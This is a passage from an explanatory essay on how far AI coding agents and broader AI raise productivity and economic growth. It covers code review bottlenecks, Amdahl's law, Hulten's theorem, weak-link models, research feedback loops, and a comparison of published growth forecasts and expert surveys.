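The estimates rule out a rise in finished work above 12 percent, but a smaller rise is possible and could be worth a lot. At a firm with 200 engineers, a 10 percent rise would be equivalent to adding 20 engineers, and the study might not have detected it. Because pull requests rose 23 percent, the 12 percent limit means that at most about half of the extra activity became additional finished work.

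A team that codes faster might put more work into each ticket, in which case the number of tickets would understate the gain. Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long each ticket would take an engineer, and found no sign that the average predicted time had changed. Ticket counts also don't measure whether the finished features became better.

Chen and Stratton found no significant effect on employment either. Their estimates rule out agents reducing a firm's total workforce, as measured by LinkedIn profiles, by more than 2.9 percent. The limit for engineers is much looser, at 13.8 percent, so the result is consistent with a firm of 100 engineers cutting 13 of those jobs because of agents. The estimates cover only the firms in the data, and engineering jobs across the market also depend on new companies and on firms that Jellyfish doesn't serve.

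### Why review holds back output

Chen and Stratton attribute the missing output to code review, in which another engineer checks that a change does what it should, fits the rest of the program and won't cause trouble later. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of code changes needed revisions. The reviewer may be the first person to read an agent's code closely.

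Review time can grow faster than the amount of code. Suppose a team submits 20 pull requests a week and each takes an hour to review. If agents raise the number of pull requests by 23 percent and each review takes 20 percent longer, weekly review time rises from 20 hours to about 29.5. Someone has to take the extra 9.5 hours from other work, or finished code has to wait for review.

When Jellyfish summarised a preliminary version of the study, which covered about 500 companies, it told its customers that code quality didn't seem to be suffering. But the August version, which covers more firms, finds more revisions after firms adopt agents. More revisions don't necessarily mean worse software, since reviewers may catch the faults before release, but catching them takes time.

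A company can also respond by reviewing less. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studies a company that ordered its developers to double their output with AI. Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The typical reviewer left no more reviews with comments than before, but approved about twice as many changes without comment.

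The company merged about the same proportion of changes as before and later reversed about the same proportion. That is some evidence that AI review caught the worst mistakes, or that many of the human reviews had added little. But teams mostly reverse changes that cause obvious trouble, so the reversal rate can miss code that works well today but is so tangled that the next engineer needs a week to change it.

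Agarwal and colleagues found signs of such delayed harm. After open-source projects adopted agents, a standard measure of how hard code is to follow rose by 35 percent in projects new to AI and 43 percent in those that had already used AI editors. Automatic warnings about possible faults rose by nearly a fifth in both groups, though the rise in the second group could be due to chance. Some projects had already diverged from their comparison group before they adopted agents, so agents may not have caused all of these increases.

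Some organisations will keep human review no matter how good AI reviewers become. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) notes that the Debian operating system project and the software security organisation OWASP require human review of every pull request, citing security and the need for a responsible person. Developers with heavy review loads, interviewed for the study at a large multinational company, hoped to focus on important, high-level concerns instead of reading every change with equal care.

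Demirer expects AI to help with some of the delays at later stages. Interviewed by Eastwood for *AI boosts worker productivity*, he recommends smaller teams, with more people assigned to merging, releasing and maintaining software. He also distinguishes technical bottlenecks, where people step in because AI does a task badly, from administrative ones such as approvals, which AI could reduce. A firm could remove many of these administrative delays with the models it already has.

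### Faster coding and the whole job

Engineers spend much of their time on work other than writing code, which limits what faster coding can do for them. Computer scientists use a rule called Amdahl's law to calculate how much a whole process gains when one part of it speeds up. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), a blog post with the same title as Demirer and colleagues' paper, applies the rule to their results. If a share p of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes

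1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. Suppose an engineer works 40 hours a week and writes code for 12 of them, or 30 percent. The other 28 hours go into finding out what users need, choosing a design, reviewing colleagues' work, tracing faults and attending meetings. The table shows how long the same week's work would take with different kinds of help from AI.

| Effect of AI | Coding (hours) | Other work (hours) | Total (hours) | Speed-up of the whole job |
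|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 28 | 40 | 1.00 |
| Coding five times as fast | 2.4 | 28 | 30.4 | 1.32 |
| Other work 1.5 times as fast | 12 | 18.7 | 30.7 | 1.30 |
| Both | 2.4 | 18.7 | 21.1 | 1.90 |
| Coding five times as fast, other work takes 10 percent longer | 2.4 | 30.8 | 33.2 | 1.20 |

Making the other work 1.5 times as fast helps almost as much as making coding five times as fast, because the other work takes much more time. Even if AI wrote all the code instantly, the engineer would still have 28 hours of other work, so the overall speed-up could not exceed 1.43 times. If making coding five times as fast also made the other work 10 percent longer, for example through extra reviews, more than a third of the gain in overall speed would disappear.

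In software work, 1.32 corresponds to a tool that writes code, and 1.90 to a technology that can also understand what people want and weigh one design against another. Both make software cheaper, so someone who calls AI a coding tool could accept either number. But a model that could do this additional work for software might well be able to do it for a tax adviser.

If AI is strong mainly at work a computer can check, the speed-up falls between those two cases. Perhaps 8 of the 28 hours not spent coding go to such work, for example reproducing a reported fault. If AI makes that work 1.5 times as fast and coding five times as fast, the week's work takes 27.7 hours instead of 40, a speed-up of 1.44 times.

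The studies don't show which of these cases describes real engineers. Amdahl's law assumes the mix of work stays the same, so if every feature needs as much code as before, code and finished features should rise together. But Chen and Stratton found 30 percent more code and at most 12 percent more finished output, so some of the extra code must have gone into longer solutions, revisions or work that never became a finished ticket. Some of it may still be useful, since engineers at Microsoft told the researchers that they now build prototypes and internal tools, and take on changes they would once have avoided.

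Agents also change what one person can attempt. Quispe and Xu (2026), in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, followed 5,346 GitHub developers and found that the number of programming languages they used in a month rose by 2.5 from an average of 0.9 when they started using Claude Code. The starting average was below one because many developers wrote no code in some months. About two thirds of the rise remained when Quispe and Xu excluded commits that Claude had helped write.

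A Python specialist who can now deliver a program in Rust, a language she doesn't know, has gained an ability that measures of speed would miss. But a developer may install Claude Code because she has decided to start a Rust project, and Quispe and Xu say their data can't rule this out. The new work is also still programming, so it is evidence of greater breadth within software but provides little evidence about ability outside it.

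### Later models and other professions

The data in the main studies end in May 2026 or earlier, before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours doubled between March and October. A trial today might therefore find a larger speed-up than METR did, though the amount of finished software would also depend on whether reviewers could keep up.

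The studies disagree about how much a better model helps. Among people who started using Claude Code within three weeks of its release, Demirer and colleagues found that the tool's effect on commits declined and then levelled off while Anthropic's best models were Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, but rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. It also points out that most field experiments compare developers who have AI with developers who don't, and so can't show what happens when a company replaces one model with a better one. Higher scores on programming tests are therefore a poor basis for predicting how much more software a company will produce.

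The percentages carry over even less well to other professions. Demirer and colleagues warn that software is by far the most advanced use of generative AI and that their estimates may not apply elsewhere. The bottleneck may also differ in size. A translator who drafts with AI may only need to read the draft through before sending it, so most of the time saved could go into completing more translations. An architect who produces drawings twice as fast still has to wait for the structural engineer and the planning office.

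## How the growth calculation changes with the description

Economists usually start with Hulten's theorem, which Charles Hulten published in 1978, to estimate how much national output rises when tasks become cheaper. The calculation uses each kind of work's share of the economy and its average cost saving.

### From a saving on one task to national output

Suppose that $20 of every $100 of GDP pays for tasks that AI can help with, and that AI cuts their cost by 30 percent. The same tasks then need only $14 worth of labour and equipment. In competitive markets, the price of labour and equipment roughly matches the value of what they produce, so the other $6 worth can produce about $6 of something else. The gain in total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital, is therefore approximately

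s × c

where s is the tasks' share of GDP and c is the average cost saving. Here that is 0.2 × 0.3, or 6 percent. If AI affects several kinds of work, the forecaster calculates s × c for each and adds the results.

*AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (Fruits and Stout, 2026) states the theorem for whole industries. An industry's weight in the total depends on the ratio of its sales to GDP, called its Domar weight, however complicated its links with suppliers and customers. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) derives the same result for AI. In its model, once firms have begun to replace labour with AI, a 1 percent improvement in AI raises GDP by 1 percent times the AI sector's Domar weight. If sales of AI services equalled 3 percent of GDP, a 10 percent improvement in AI would raise GDP by about 0.3 percent.

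The theorem already covers part of what other industries gain from cheap software. When a freight company pays 30 percent less for a routing program, the developer is passing on its own saving, so a forecaster who counted a gain for each would count the same saving twice. The theorem leaves out the benefit of software that businesses buy only because it has become cheaper. If they bought about twice as much at the lower price, the gain from software worth 1 percent of GDP would be roughly 0.43 percent of GDP instead of 0.3. The addition is fairly small because businesses didn't think the extra programs were worth the old price.

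The estimate also assumes that workers replaced by AI find equally valuable work. A bank that replaces ten programmers with AI lowers its costs, but national output rises only when those programmers start producing something elsewhere.

### A small estimate from a broad list of tasks

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) uses the theorem to estimate that AI will raise total factor productivity by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years, one of the best-known low estimates. The table shows the calculation.

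| Step | Percent |
|---|---|
| Tasks exposed to AI, as a share of US wages | 19.9 |
| Part of those tasks that firms could profitably automate within ten years | 23 |
| Affected share of the economy (19.9 × 23 percent) | 4.6 |
| Average saving in labour costs on an affected task | 27 |
| Saving in total costs, since labour is only part of the cost | 14.4 |
| Gain in total factor productivity (4.6 × 14.4 percent) | 0.66 |

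The exposed tasks come from many occupations, so the low result doesn't depend on treating AI as a coding tool. It comes mostly from the assumption that firms will automate less than a quarter of those tasks. That number comes from research on computer vision, which may be a poor guide to language models. If firms automated 60 percent of the exposed tasks, the same calculation would give 1.7 percent.

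The 27 percent figure is also old, as it is the average from two experiments with early tools. In one, ChatGPT cut the time professionals took to complete writing tasks by about 40 percent. In the other, an AI assistant made call-centre workers 14 percent more productive. Unlike today's agents, neither tool could work through a long task by itself.

Acemoglu thought even 0.66 percent might be too high, because the early evidence came from easy-to-learn tasks. In hard-to-learn tasks, the right decision depends on many details of the situation, and there is no objective measure of whether a decision was right. Telling a customer how to reset a password is easy to learn, but deciding whether to waive a fee to keep that customer is hard, because the company will never know what would have happened otherwise. With smaller savings on the hard tasks, his estimate falls to 0.53 percent.

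This distinction closely resembles the one between checkable and open-ended work. A forecaster who accepts the distinction needs a separate estimate of the cost saving for each kind of task, as well as a list of the tasks AI can do.

### The same saving under each description

The next table applies a 30 percent saving to three illustrative shares of GDP. These shares are smaller than the shares of working hours in the earlier invented economy, and nobody has measured the second or third.

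| Description of AI | Affected share of GDP (percent) | Gain over ten years (percent) | Gain per year (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tool | 1 | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| Strong at checkable work | 8 | 2.4 | 0.24 |
| General reasoning technology | 20 | 6 | 0.6 |

Wage statistics give a rough check on the 1 percent. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 1.66 million software developers in May 2023, with average pay of about $138,000. Together they earned about $230 billion, or 0.8 percent of that year's GDP. This leaves out testers, web developers and employers' contributions to health insurance and pensions, but it includes the many hours developers spend on things other than code. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) puts software at 2 percent of GDP, which would double the gain to 0.6 percent. Either way, the direct effect of a coding tool is far too small to show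 up clearly in growth statistics.

The 20 percent share is much less certain, and the gain changes in proportion to it. A 10 percent share would give a 3 percent gain, and a 40 percent share would give 12 percent. The saving may also differ between rows, and slow review may keep it well below 30 percent for finished software.

### How much the remaining work holds back

Hulten's theorem works best for small improvements. If AI made some kinds of work almost free, the limit on output would be the work it hadn't changed. How tight that limit is depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily producers can replace one kind of work with another. If automated work becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to other work and the elasticity is 0.5, firms use only about 5 percent more of it relative to the rest. With that elasticity, output as a multiple of today's is

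1 / (s/X + (1 − s)/Z)

where s is the automated work's share of the economy, and X and Z are the amounts of automated and other work as multiples of today's. When X becomes unlimited, s/X shrinks to nothing. If the amount of other work stays the same, Z is 1 and output can rise to at most 1/(1 − s). For a share of 1 percent, that is a gain of about 1 percent. For a share of 20 percent, it is 25 percent.

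This limit holds only if the people who used to do the automated work add nothing to the remaining tasks. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) let them move to those tasks. In their formula, output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s)² at the same elasticity, so the gains become about 2 percent and 56 percent. The table shows the percentage rise in output under each assumption.

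| Share of the economy (percent) | 30 percent saving | Unlimited, nobody moves, elasticity 0.2 | Unlimited, nobody moves, elasticity 0.5 | Unlimited, people move, elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 2 |
| 20 | 6 | 5.7 | 25 | 56 |
| 50 | 15 | 19 | 100 | 300 |

If AI is a coding tool, every entry in the table is small, so the choice of elasticity matters little. If it is a general reasoning technology, the results in the 20 percent row differ by a factor of ten. Much of that difference depends on whether people can change jobs. Even if firms had to combine automated and other work in fixed proportions, output would rise 25 percent once the fifth of the economy's inputs that AI freed moved to the remaining work. A programmer can't become a nurse in a month, so the columns in which nobody moves describe the early years better.

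### Jones's weak links

The Stanford economist Charles Jones calls the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) traces the idea to a model that the economist Michael Kremer published in 1993. Kremer named it the O-ring model after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The launch would have failed even if every other part had been perfect. Similarly, a company that designs a phone ten times as fast still has to manufacture it, sell it and deal with customers.

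Jones calculates that infinite software would make Americans just 2 percent richer. In another of his illustrations, which Conversable Economist reports, AI replaces all cognitive labour, or half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by only 19 percent. The formula above gives the 2 percent figure with an elasticity of 0.5 and the 19 percent figure with an elasticity of 0.2. If the elasticity were 0.2 in both cases, infinite software would add only about 0.5 percent.

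The history of computing offers some evidence for weak links. A computer chip today has tens of millions of times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, but incomes have not grown nearly as fast. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) adds that the share of US business income paid to computers fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent recently. If firms could easily have replaced other inputs with computing, they would have bought so much more of it that computers' share of income rose despite the falling price. But the share did rise in the late 1990s, when computers were also getting cheaper, so a low elasticity of substitution can't be the whole explanation.

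Economists disagree about how low the elasticity is. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87 and think values below about 0.33, which would block very large gains, are probably too low. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. They argue that estimates like those in the higher range measure how easily firms replace labour with capital overall, including by automating more tasks, so the elasticity between the tasks themselves must be lower. For example, a restaurant can replace a dishwasher with a machine, but it can't make up for a missing cook by washing more plates.

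The elasticity matters less than it seems if AI leaves only a small part of the economy unautomated. Suppose machines do 90 percent of all work at almost no cost. With an elasticity of 0.3, Erdil and Besiroglu's formula still gives a 27-fold rise in output if all workers can move to the remaining tenth, but only a 2.7-fold rise if none move. Jones and Tonetti get much slower growth because machines in their model improve gradually, and tasks switch to machines only when machines become cheaper than people.

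Jones and Tonetti's history of automation also suggests that growth depends more on the range of tasks machines do than on how well they do a few. They calculate that if US businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, but machines had still improved as fast as they did, 87 percent of productivity growth up to 2023 would have disappeared. If so, AI that keeps getting better only at code would contribute less and less to growth. The 87 percent figure is fragile, however, because no statistics record which tasks firms had automated in each year. Jones and Tonetti estimated this by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research, and they call it a "heroic measurement".

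In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post replying to Jones, Bayesian Investor points out that Jones assumes a fixed set of tasks and extends a century-long trend in which about 2 percent of the remaining ones are automated each year. Bayesian Investor expects growth to reach at least 30 percent, and thinks the disagreement probably stems from different beliefs about how general AI will be. If AI is a coding tool, the other tasks would have to be automated by other means, but a sufficiently general system could take them over one after another, which would make the slow historical trend a poor guide.

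### A higher level or faster growth

A 6 percent gain in output over ten years raises annual growth from, say, 2 percent to about 2.6 percent for that decade. Growth then returns to 2 percent, and the country stays 6 percent richer than it would have been. If growth instead remained at 2.6 percent, the country would be 34 percent richer after fifty years than if it had grown at 2 percent. Hulten's theorem estimates the rise in the level of output, and dividing that rise by ten to get an annual figure can make it look like a lasting change in growth.

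*Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) explains the difference with three older inventions. The light bulb let people see better at work and reduced accidents, but once every workplace had one, it stopped adding to growth. The electric dynamo kept growth higher for longer. Factories had previously driven their machines with belts from a central engine, and electricity let owners rearrange the whole building. A series of further inventions followed, each with its own temporary boost to growth. The microscope made research more productive, which helped people make discoveries that had nothing to do with microscopes.

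A coding tool could be like any of the three. If it only lets companies produce the same programs at lower cost, it resembles the light bulb. If cheap software lets a hospital reorganise how it schedules operations, it is closer to the dynamo. A general reasoning technology could also resemble the light bulb, if every office drafted its letters and reports faster and nothing else changed. The range of tasks AI can do therefore doesn't by itself determine how long it will affect growth.

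Continuing improvement also distinguishes the dynamo from the light bulb. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, updated 2026) compares a $349 graphics chip from 2007 with a $299 one from 2024 that does about fifty times as many calculations per second. By that comparison, the price of computing fell 24 percent a year for 17 years. If such improvements raised the saving on affected tasks from 30 percent in one decade to 50 percent in the next, the 20 percent share would produce a second increase in output after the first had ended.

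The 2025 paper found "substantial evidence" that generative AI resembles both the dynamo and the microscope, while the update reports only "suggestive evidence". The update describes AI systems that clean up images of distant galaxies, fill gaps in data and simulate parts of drug discovery. These uses show that AI can help researchers, but not how many more discoveries result.

If AI could replace workers completely, an economy could also grow faster by building computers to add labour. Erdil and Besiroglu put the computing cost of a simulated worker at about $15,000, based on a rough estimate of how much computation the human brain does. At that cost, an economy that saved and invested about 20 percent of its output could grow by more than 30 percent a year, even without new inventions. If the brain does ten times as much computation as they assumed, growth that fast looks unlikely at 2023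 hardware prices. Their calculation also ignores the cost of robots and requires AI that can do physical work, which goes beyond the definition of a general reasoning technology.

### A coding tool in the laboratory

AI that only wrote code could still speed up research, as the microscope did, which makes the contrast between 0.3 percent and 6 percent less clear. A biologist might test more hypotheses if software for analysing gene sequences took an hour to write instead of a week. A calculation based on Hulten's theorem would count only the time saved, even though a resulting drug could benefit millions of people.

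Research has this larger effect because people can use an idea without using it up. Jones, in *AI and Economic Growth*, points out that making a million workers more productive with computers takes a million computers, whereas a single new idea can help any number of them. Economists often describe the growth of productivity A with the rule

growth rate of A = k × I^λ / A^φ

where k is a constant and I is the amount of research. A larger λ means that additional research helps more, and a larger φ means that new ideas become harder to find more quickly. If research effort becomes m times as large as it would have been, productivity eventually becomes m^(λ/φ) times as high. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate of about 0.32 for λ/φ in the US economy.

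Suppose researchers in all fields spend 10 percent of their time writing code, and AI makes this part five times as fast. By Amdahl's law, they could do about 9 percent more research, and productivity would eventually be about 2.7 percent higher. That is nine times the direct gain of 0.3 percent, even though the AI only writes code.

The 2.7 percent would take decades to arrive. Productivity that had been growing by 1 percent a year would at first grow by only about 1.09 percent. The calculation also assumes that researchers spend the saved time on equally good research. Because ideas get harder to find, growth eventually slows to its old rate. In this model, even a microscope permanently raises growth only if it keeps improving or if its effects feed back into research.

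A general reasoning technology would still help more. If AI also made the other 90 percent of research 1.5 times as fast, research effort would rise to 1.61 times its previous level and productivity would eventually be about 17 percent higher. Weak links limit research too. Jones points out that computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

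### When the research is about AI

In AI research, feedback could make the eventual effect much larger. Researchers write software that trains and runs models, and better models help with the next round of research. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the simplest version of this feedback. Once AI can do all AI research, better algorithms let developers run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers find still better algorithms.

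Whether the process speeds up or fades depends on the returns to research. If algorithms become 10 percent better, developers can run the equivalent of 10 percent more researchers. If each 1 percent of additional research improves algorithms by 1.2 percent, the next improvements are 12 percent and then 14.4 percent, and the process accelerates. With the economy-wide figure of 0.32, the next improvements shrink to 3.2 percent and then about 1 percent, and the total improvement is roughly 15 percent. Epoch AI explains that, in the conventional model, one can judge the returns by checking whether algorithms have historically improved faster than research effort has grown.

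The returns could be lower than that comparison suggests if research doesn't divide well among many workers. A thousand AI researchers can't finish a month-long experiment in an hour if each step depends on the result of the previous one. They may also have to wait for chips, since better algorithms don't produce more of them.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes several sectors whose discoveries help one another, and a financial loop in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In the simpler terms of World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, each dollar spent on running AI must eventually return more than a dollar of output.

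In Davidson and colleagues' simulation, full automation of software research and only 5 percent automation in other sectors produce a singularity, the point at which output becomes infinite, within six years. No real economy can reach that point, so the result is better read as a sign of extremely fast growth.

Jones and Tonetti also let automation speed up research, but growth accelerates far more slowly in their model. If AI continues historical patterns, growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, incomes become infinite around 2060. The two papers differ partly because Jones and Tonetti base the speed of automation on past decades, while Davidson and colleagues base it on recent AI progress. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent the explosion if automation spreads fast enough. No machine in past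 decades could do research, and because recent trends come mostly from tests with clear answers, they may exaggerate how soon AI will do all of it.

"Full automation of software research" covers much more than writing code. It also includes choosing experiments, noticing that a promising result came from a mistake, and deciding when to give up. If coding takes 40 percent of an AI researcher's time, Amdahl's law implies that instant coding would make the researcher at most 1.67 times as fast. Judgement was the main weakness in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, although OpenAI's estimates suggest that agents are getting better at research tasks that take a few hours.

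A forecaster could regard today's AI as a coding tool and still expect rapid growth, because they expect faster coding to help developers build a more general successor. The direct gain of 0.3 percent would then be a reasonable estimate for the current tool but far too low for AI over the coming decades. How much to add depends on whether researchers who code faster can also learn to automate the rest of their work.

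## What published growth forecasts assume about AI's breadth

The best-known growth forecasts all assume that AI can help with work in many occupations, not only coding. The low forecasts are low because of their other assumptions. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) compares 14 forecasts from March 2023 to September 2025, whose estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth range from under 0.1 to about 30 percentage points.

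The table breaks down seven of the published forecasts. One is Acemoglu's low estimate. The others are from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania; the OECD; Goldman Sachs; Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek; Korinek and Suh; and Epoch AI's GATE model. Acemoglu and the OECD forecast total factor productivity, while Goldman Sachs forecasts labour productivity and the two highest figures are total growth rates.

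| Forecast | Work AI can do | Saving on that work | Bottlenecks | Feedback through research | Added growth a year (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 4.6% of tasks within ten years | 27% of labour costs | only 23% of exposed tasks are worth automating | none | 0.07 |
| Penn Wharton | about 10% of GDP | 25% of labour costs, rising to 40% | the same 23%, and gradual adoption | none | 0.15 |
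| OECD (2024, for the US) | varies by industry | 30% | slow adoption; spending shifts to industries AI helps less | none | 0.25 to 0.6 |
| Goldman Sachs | up to a quarter of current work, none of it physical | no single figure | gains follow widespread adoption | none listed | 1.5 |
| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek | cognitive work, about 60% of the economy | workers produce 30% more | gains take ten years to arrive | adds 1 point a year | 2.8 |
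| Korinek and Suh | everything within 20 years | machines replace workers | none once AI can do every task | not needed for the result | about 18 (total) |
| Epoch AI (GATE) | eventually everything | machines replace workers | computing power and investment | yes | about 30 (total) |

Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek multiply 60 percent of the economy by a 30 percent gain to get 18 percent over ten years, before counting any effect on research. Acemoglu's calculation has the same form, but his result of 0.66 percent is about 27 times smaller. His narrower view of what AI can do accounts for a factor of three, because he counts 19.9 percent of work as exposed to AI instead of 60 percent. Slow automation accounts for a factor of more than four, because he expects firms to automate only 23 percent of that exposed work. The smaller saving he assumes, 14.4 percent instead of 30 percent, accounts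 for a factor of two.

Forecasts that agree often rely on the same estimates or on each other. The IMF's forecast for Europe uses Acemoglu's figures for exposure, automation and savings, and Penn Wharton uses his 23 percent figure. If that figure is wrong for language models, several low forecasts are wrong for the same reason. At the high end, the Bank for International Settlements assumed an extra 1.5 percentage points of growth a year because Goldman Sachs and Baily and his co-authors had published similar estimates.

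Some economists estimate AI's effect on growth by comparing it with earlier technologies, which avoids having to decide which tasks AI can do. Aghion and Bunel calculate that AI would add 1.3 percentage points a year to growth if it resembled electricity in 1920s Europe, and 0.8 if it resembled digital technology in the United States in the 1990s. When they instead used the task method, which does depend on which tasks AI can do, they got 0.68.

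Only the two highest forecasts require AI that can do everything, which goes well beyond a general reasoning technology. Even GATE's lead author, Ege Erdil, says he does not personally expect 30 percent growth in the United States over the next ten years. Adoption alone can make a large difference to a forecast. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says AI Could Nearly Double US Productivity Growth*, Anthropic based its estimate on the whole US economy adopting AI, with no improvement in the models.

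### A survey that separates AI progress from growth

A published forecast usually combines a view of AI with a view of the economy, so a low one could come from doubts about either. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed people about the two separately. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, ran the survey with the Chicago Fed and several universities between October 2025 and February 2026. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. Respondents took eight hours on average to complete the survey.

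Respondents read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030. A capability counted only if an AI system could match professionals' reliability and cost no more than their pay, but it did not have to be in use. Respondents estimated the probability that a future panel of experts would choose each description as the best match, then forecast the economy under each one. The table summarises the descriptions and the economists' answers.

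| | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance software jobs | half of those that take a person eight hours | almost all that take up to five days | no human freelancer does better |
| Office work | drafts emails, resolves most customer complaints | runs projects lasting several days | outperforms paralegals and bookkeepers, runs a company like a very competent chief executive |
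| Research | good literature reviews | faster improvements, with human assistants | years of research in days, weeks or months |
| Robots | load dishwashers slowly in some homes | do so as fast as people in any US home | also fix the plumbing, in any home in the world |
| Probability (average) | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| Annual GDP growth, 2025–2029 (median) | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| Annual GDP growth, 2045–2049 (median) | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% |

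Economists gave a 61 percent chance to moderate or rapid AI progress. Yet when Karger and colleagues asked for a growth forecast without specifying a scenario, the median economist expected 2.5 percent a year in both periods. That is higher than most official and private forecasts for the first period, which were close to 2 percent, but barely above the 2.4 percent of the previous five years.

Doubt about AI's abilities can't explain much of this caution. If we weight the growth forecasts for 2025–2029 by the probabilities in the table, the average is also about 2.5 percent. Tripling the chance of rapid progress to 42 percent, and shrinking the chances of the other two scenarios in proportion, would raise the average only to about 2.7 percent. Even an economist who was certain of rapid progress, but shared the median view of its effects, would expect growth of 3.3 percent. The AI in the rapid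 scenario is also broader than a general reasoning technology, since it includes robots that can do physical work.

A second panel supports this reading. In February 2026, the median economist in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gave rapid progress a 20 percent chance, twice the median in the main survey, yet the panel's median growth forecast for 2030 was still 2.5 percent. Both surveys ended before the AI advances of autumn 2026, so economists might now consider rapid progress more likely, but that alone would not change their growth forecasts much.

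The forecasts for work change more. In January 2025, 62.6 percent of American adults had a job or were looking for one. Economists expected this share to fall to 61.0 percent in 2030 and 58.3 percent in 2050, mostly because of demographic change. With rapid AI progress, they expected 59.3 and 55.0 percent. Comparing the rapid and slow scenarios, Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of the fall by 2050, or about 10 million jobs, to AI. Economists were also much less certain about growth in the rapid scenario. Their median range for 2045–2049, meant to cover the outcome 80 percent of the time, was 1 to 7 percent. People who work on AI had a higher median growth forecast of 5.3 percent.

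Karger and colleagues use these answers to dispute Cunningham's conclusion that forecasters disagree mainly about how quickly AI will improve. They attribute about 79 percent of the variance in economists' growth forecasts for 2030 to individual economists' uncertainty about growth within a given scenario, 16 percent to disagreement between economists about growth in the same scenario, and only 0.3 percent to disagreement about which scenario would occur.

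That last figure is small partly because most economists expect similar growth in all three scenarios, so it hardly matters which one they think likely. The two conclusions may both be right, because they concern different groups. Cunningham's comparison includes models that assume full automation, and few survey respondents expected anything like the results of those models.

The survey has other limits. Of the 4,866 experts contacted, 147 completed it, and only two of the economists in the final sample had been chosen for being well known. The screen displayed past growth prominently, which may have pulled forecasts towards it. The near-term forecasts cover 2025 to 2029, but the scenarios describe AI at a later date. The forecasts for the late 2040s avoid that problem and are only slightly higher.

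### Reasons for caution and the replies

Economists most often cited slow and uneven adoption to explain their forecasts, pointing out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Even if AI progressed rapidly, they expected it to assist with 24 percent of working hours in 2030 and 62 percent in 2050.

The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* gives further reasons why AI's effect on growth could be limited. Power plants and data centres take years to build. An ageing population, trade wars and falling immigration could offset part of the gain. Some economists thought very capable AI might reduce growth by putting many people out of work or causing unrest. Others doubted double-digit growth because no developed economy has sustained it.

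Slow adoption explains the forecast for 2030 better than the one for 2050. By the late 2040s, businesses would have had almost twenty years to adopt AI that can run a company, yet the median economist still expects growth of only 3.5 percent. The smaller workforce explains some of this, since economists expected labour productivity to grow by 4.0 percent a year in the same scenario. The rest must reflect lasting limits, such as weak links, or a belief that history is a good guide.

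Respondents with the highest growth forecasts replied that scientific breakthroughs would outweigh the obstacles. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey objects to a growth model in which new ideas improve every task in the same general way. Companies have a strong incentive to direct research at whatever holds them back. If code review delays every release, for instance, a tool that speeds up review is worth more than another that writes code. Coey also thinks such models should allow for AI that improves itself.

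Science also has bottlenecks, some of them physical. The economist Ben Jones (not Charles Jones) and his co-authors estimated what would happen if AI did all research work that requires no physical activity. According to EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* (2026), output could rise as much as 15-fold in computer science and statistics, but only three- or fourfold in chemistry and biology, where experiments still take time.

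Those gains would matter for growth without making it explosive. If research effort throughout the economy tripled once, productivity would eventually rise by about 42 percent, according to the rule for research and productivity with the same estimate of 0.32. Spread over fifty years, that adds roughly 0.7 points a year. For growth to get near 30 percent a year, the additional output would have to fund more research, or AI would have to replace most physical labour as well.

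### Shenk's three assumptions

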